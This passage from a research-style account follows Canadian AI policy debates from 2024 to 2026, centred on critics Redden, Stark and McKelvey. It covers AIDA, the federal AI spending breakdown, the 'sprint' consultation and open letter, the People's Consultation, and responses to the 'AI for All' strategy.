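It is unclear whether Redden's team still updates the TAG Register. Das and colleagues, writing in 2026, gave its total as 303, the same as at launch, so it may not have grown. The government has promised to improve its own list. Under the commitment in Open Government Partnership's *Publish a Government of Canada Artificial Intelligence (AI) Register*, the register would include how each model was trained, how departments measure its success and what they do about bias. The first version has no fields for these. The government consulted the public from January to March 2026 and said it would publish the results in the autumn. In June 2026, the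 Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reported that it was drafting the second version on schedule, for publication by the end of the year.

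## Redden and Stark in the debate over Canadian AI policy, 2024 to 2026

The TAG Register came out while Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have been Canada's first law on AI. The government had introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on consumer privacy and data. On 11 April 2024, Redden and Fenwick McKelvey argued in The Conversation that Parliament should split AIDA from the rest of the bill and send it back for public consultation and redrafting.

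Their first objection was that AIDA would not apply to the government's own AI, although their register had just listed 303 tools, nearly all of them federal. Public-sector unions and the Canadian Labour Congress also wanted the law to cover departments and agencies. Redden and McKelvey pointed out that the European Union's AI Act and a White House executive order both applied to government. The European comparison is good, but the American one is weaker because an executive order is a president's instruction to agencies, and Canada already had something similar in its 2019 directive on automated decisions.

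The government presented AIDA as a law for the private sector. The Prime Minister's Office said it would focus on the systems with the greatest impact on health, safety and human rights. Separate rules for departments are reasonable in principle, but departments had published few assessments under the existing directive. The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to clarify which systems AIDA would cover. According to The Logic, these systems included tools used by police, health-care providers and the courts. AIDA might therefore have covered some public-sector software through the companies that sell it, but probably not the tools that departments build themselves.

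Redden and McKelvey also objected that the government had rushed AIDA without meaningful public consultation. The Prime Minister's Office said it had "engaged extensively with stakeholders". Both accounts can be true. According to *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025), the government held no public consultation before introducing the bill. Afterwards the responsible department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), hosted more than 300 invitation-only meetings on Bill C-27, nine of them with members of civil society.

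Researchers at three universities had already raised both objections in a report published by the Dais (2023), a Toronto policy institute. They had called for adequate consultation and for AIDA to cover government institutions. Redden and McKelvey could now add a count of what the bill would leave out.

### The Shaping AI study

They also drew on *Northern Lights and Silicon Dreams*, a report on AI governance in Canada from 2011 to 2022 that appeared the same day. McKelvey coordinated the research with Sophie Toupin as the Canadian part of Shaping AI, a project in which teams in Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and France studied ten years of public discussion of AI. McKelvey (2024) explained in *New Report* that the Canadian report's chapters cover algorithmic impact assessments, ethics in federal procurement, consultations on facial recognition, a research institute's role in AI policy,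 and racially biased technology in the immigration system.

The report has four main findings:

- Canadian governments treat AI mainly as economic and industrial policy, and national pride in the technology discourages criticism.
- AI governance is uncoordinated, with no clear duty to consult the public or effective way for people to give feedback.
- Policy has little to say about Indigenous rights and data sovereignty, the creative and cultural sectors, or the environment.
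- The federal government is itself an important developer and user of AI, which proposed legislation neglected.

Case studies like these can show how officials made policy and whom they left out, but not how common the failings were. The study period also ends in the year the government introduced AIDA, so the report can support criticism of the thinking behind the bill. Evidence about later consultation has to come from other sources, such as the count of invitation-only meetings.

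AIDA lapsed on 6 January 2025, when prorogation, the formal end of a parliamentary session, killed all the bills still before Parliament. Brandusescu and Sieber argue that AIDA's flaws drew so much criticism and caused so much delay that the bill ran out of time. The critics had wanted a better bill, rather than no bill. Brandusescu and Sieber also identify a conflict of interest that Redden and McKelvey had not discussed. ISED's job was to promote the AI industry as well as regulate it, and the minister would have appointed the commissioner who enforced the law.

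### Four per cent of $2.4 billion

Four days before the article appeared, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced $2.4 billion of spending on AI. Redden and McKelvey complained that only four per cent would go to AI's social impacts. They listed these as "vague existential risks", help for workers who might lose their jobs, and a "paltry" sum for the new AI and data commissioner. The Prime Minister's Office gave this breakdown:

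| Measure | Millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity and infrastructure | 2,000 | 83.2% |
| Start-ups and adoption, through regional agencies | 200 | 8.3% |
| AI projects at small and medium-sized businesses | 100 | 4.2% |
| Training for workers affected by AI | 50 | 2.1% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | 2.1% |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner | 5.1 | 0.2% |

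The last three items add up to $105.1 million, or 4.4 per cent of the total, so the complaint is accurate. "Existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival, is Redden and McKelvey's own description of the Safety Institute's work. The government said the institute would help Canada protect itself against "advanced or nefarious AI systems, including to specific communities". That wording is vague, but it covers more than human extinction.

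The clearest remark on AI safety that Redden is known to have made is this one, a few words in a co-written article about something else. It shows that she and McKelvey thought the government had described the danger poorly, but not how likely she thinks a catastrophe is or whether she would oppose research into preventing one. Brandusescu and Sieber later argued more fully against the emphasis on safety, which they said favours technical problems such as system performance over inequality, privacy and environmental damage.

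There is a good case for spending public money on severe risks even when they are hard to specify. A government can learn from a faulty benefits system, fix or cancel it, and compensate the victims, although Redden's research shows how slowly this happens. It may get no such chance after a very large or irreversible disaster. AI companies also have too little reason to pay for prevention when other people would bear most of the losses. Research is one way to find out whether a vague risk is real. At the announcement in Montreal, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said many of his colleagues were "very worried about the trajectory that AI is taking" and praised the plan for an institute, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

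In July 2026 the government took up part of this problem by opening a consultation on how to track serious AI incidents and the activity of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists both among the areas where further action may be needed. This is evidence of a gap in monitoring rather than of an approaching catastrophe, but a safety institute could do the work of filling that gap.

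The institute took very little money from the other social programmes. It received the same amount as the workers' training, while computing received 40 times as much.

### The open letter against the 30-day "sprint"

After AIDA lapsed, the government turned to a new national AI strategy. In September 2025 Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, announced a task force and a "30-day national sprint" of consultation, which ran from 1 to 31 October. Civil liberties and digital rights groups that had worked on AIDA organised a protest. On 24 October, in *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI*, McKelvey (2025) asked fellow researchers to sign a joint letter. He said the short timeline took no account of his findings about the lack of public engagement.

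The letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, is on the website of the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA). It made three demands:

1. Extend the deadline to 2 February 2026.
2. Reconstitute the task force so that it represented people more fairly and could deal with threats from AI.
3. Rewrite the survey, which the signatories thought used leading questions and put business first.

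The signatories refused to take part in the consultation and called it a facade for a plan the government had already chosen. They listed ten kinds of harm, focusing mainly on generative AI and automated decisions: work and inequality, the environment, Indigenous rights, racism, violence against women, the exclusion of LGBTQ people, mental health, privacy and surveillance, disability, and the spread of false information. Their examples include some close to Redden's and Stark's research, such as welfare systems that wrongly accuse people of fraud and software that tries to predict sexual orientation, and some further from it, such as suicides after long conversations with chatbots.

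Redden and Stark both signed the letter as individuals, giving Western University as their affiliation. The centre is not among the 41 organisations listed, and Centivany and Hearn do not appear among the signatories. According to the letter, its signatories are united in opposing the consultation but may disagree on particular points and on what to do about AI. The signatures are therefore good evidence that Redden and Stark objected to the process, but poor evidence of what either thinks about data centres or chatbots.

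The government has explained the aims of the consultation better than its timetable. *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026), ISED's summary report, says the strategy was meant to strengthen Canada's "competitive edge" and protect its digital sovereignty, meaning control over its own data and computing. More than 11,000 people took part in the consultation, which the department presented in the report as proof of its commitment to democratic engagement.

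A large response does not show whether the deadline was fair. Scassa observed in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources, and more people might have answered if they had been given longer. The public got no extension. The task force was also supposed to report within about a month, but its reports came out only in early February, around the deadline the letter had proposed for the public.

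The complaint about the task force is only partly right. About half of the 28 people named in ISED's *AI Strategy Taskforce* came from companies, investment firms or business groups, and none represented a human rights or civil liberties organisation. But the members also included a researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees, the head of the First Nations Technology Council and a co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation. According to Scassa, the task force had no Black members until the government added a law student after a group of Black scholars complained.

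Another task force member, Taylor Owen of the Center for Media, Technology and Democracy, argued for regulation. His *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* cited figures showing that 85 per cent of Canadians wanted government oversight of AI. He thought Canada could provide this oversight through existing mechanisms, without a separate AI law.

The department used four AI models to sort the public's 64,600 answers to its 26 questions. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor, accused the department of leaving out part of what people had said. He ran the task force's reports through two AI models and got different results, which suggested to him that the department had played down disagreement. Scassa credited the department with disclosing its use of AI and publishing the raw data, which allowed Geist to check its work. But she noticed that respondents had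 repeatedly asked for strict regulation and liability laws, while the report's conclusion referred to certification, audits and literacy programmes. She called this a "rather convenient consensus" around what the government probably wanted already.

### The People's Consultation

The letter's organisers had promised their own consultation, and they launched the People's Consultation on AI on 21 January 2026. They accepted submissions from any individual or group until 15 March. Carson (2026), in *People's Consultation on AI*, describes an online form, a template and a guide to running local discussions, which groups could adapt to their size and circumstances. The organisers also promised to publish the submissions.

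Redden endorsed the launch of the People's Consultation on AI. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's announcement, *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), quotes her as "Co-Director Starling Centre" but doesn't name the centre as an organiser. She urged the government to ignore the hype about AI, consult people properly, write enforceable protections and ensure "rights of refusal". The last of these recalls the "no go" areas in her 2022 report on cancelled systems.

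The consultation drew 65 submissions, which the organisers sent on 30 March to Prime Minister Mark Carney, Solomon and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, as Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether Redden, Stark or the centre made a submission. Several submissions raised job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory equity and human rights assessments for AI in the public sector, which would fill part of the gap that Redden and McKelvey had found in AIDA. ICLMG (2026) pointed to the European approach, which sorts systems by risk and bans the riskiest.

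Sixty-five submissions is far fewer than 11,000, though a single submission could represent a whole organisation or a neighbourhood meeting. Contributors had heard about the project mostly through advocacy groups, universities and civic networks, so their views, like the government's survey, were not a representative sample of Canadian opinion. The exercise was better suited to collecting detailed proposals. McKelvey, who helped with it, said in June that the organisers were still analysing the results and that he was struck by how pragmatically the organisations discussed AI.

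### The directors' response to "AI for All"

The government released its national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026, according to UBC News' *UBC experts on the federal government's AI strategy* (2026). The next day, The Walrus published comments from several experts in *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), including one from Centivany, under the centre's name, with Dorotea Gucciardo, Hearn, Redden and Stark. All four directors put their names to this comment, so it is much better evidence of the centre's position than the open letter.

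They mainly argue that the government values public trust only because it wants people to adopt AI. Under the strategy, the government would respond to Canadians' distrust of the technology by teaching them about it, offering financial incentives and building it into public services. The directors think this distrust is healthy, given the evidence that automated systems can discriminate or wrongly deny people services. They also doubt that the strategy will make Canada less dependent on big American companies, since the government has recently signed contracts with firms such as Palantir.

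Other contributors to The Walrus supported parts of this. Blair Attard-Frost of the University of Alberta wrote that trust was the strategy's stated "North Star", but that the strategy relied largely on voluntary standards and certification. Attard-Frost thought AIDA, despite its flaws, had at least contained some clear requirements for companies and rules on public disclosure. Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, found that only one of the strategy's six pillars dealt with protection and safety. But Maroussia Lévesque of Harvard Law School welcomed the plans to attract researchers and form alliances with other countries. Sheldon Fernandez, a former chief executive of an AI company, approved of the goals on privacy and literacy, but thought Canada's aversion to risk was holding back adoption.

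The directors' best evidence concerns the Canada Revenue Agency. They wrote that their "recent scan" had found more than 218 AI applications in use or on trial there. The Federal AI Register lists 409 systems at 42 institutions, so either the register omits many systems or the directors counted more broadly, perhaps by including small trials or features of commercial software. They did not explain their method. They also wrote that the agency had recalled its chatbot, Charlie, because 67 per cent of its answers were wrong, but gave no source or sample size. The scan could be the centre's most important research on government AI, and the directors should publish the list of applications.

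The statement goes too far in places. The directors wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of Canadians do not trust AI. A 2025 survey cited by Attard-Frost found that 34 per cent were willing to trust it, which leaves a clear majority but not an overwhelming one. The directors also quoted Machiavelli's advice that rulers should be ready to make people believe "by force". Putting AI into public services can leave people with no practical way to avoid it, which is a serious objection, but training programmes and financial incentives are not force. The complaint about Solomon's use of AI to review public comments also omits the human checks the department reported.

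Since June the government has started to add some of the missing rules. Bill C-36 would give a new regulator power over surveillance pricing, in which a company works out what people will pay and charges them more. The magazine Policy Options (2026) objected that a rule about personal information misses prices based on patterns in other people's data. A company can estimate what someone will pay from the behaviour of similar customers, even if that person has shared nothing. Redden had studied the same problem in risk scores.

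The July consultation on transparency lasted two months, twice as long as the "sprint". But the argument over who gets to advise the government has continued. In October 2026, AI by All published an open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, asking Carney for permanent seats for civil society, Indigenous peoples and equity-seeking communities on his new National Council on AI.
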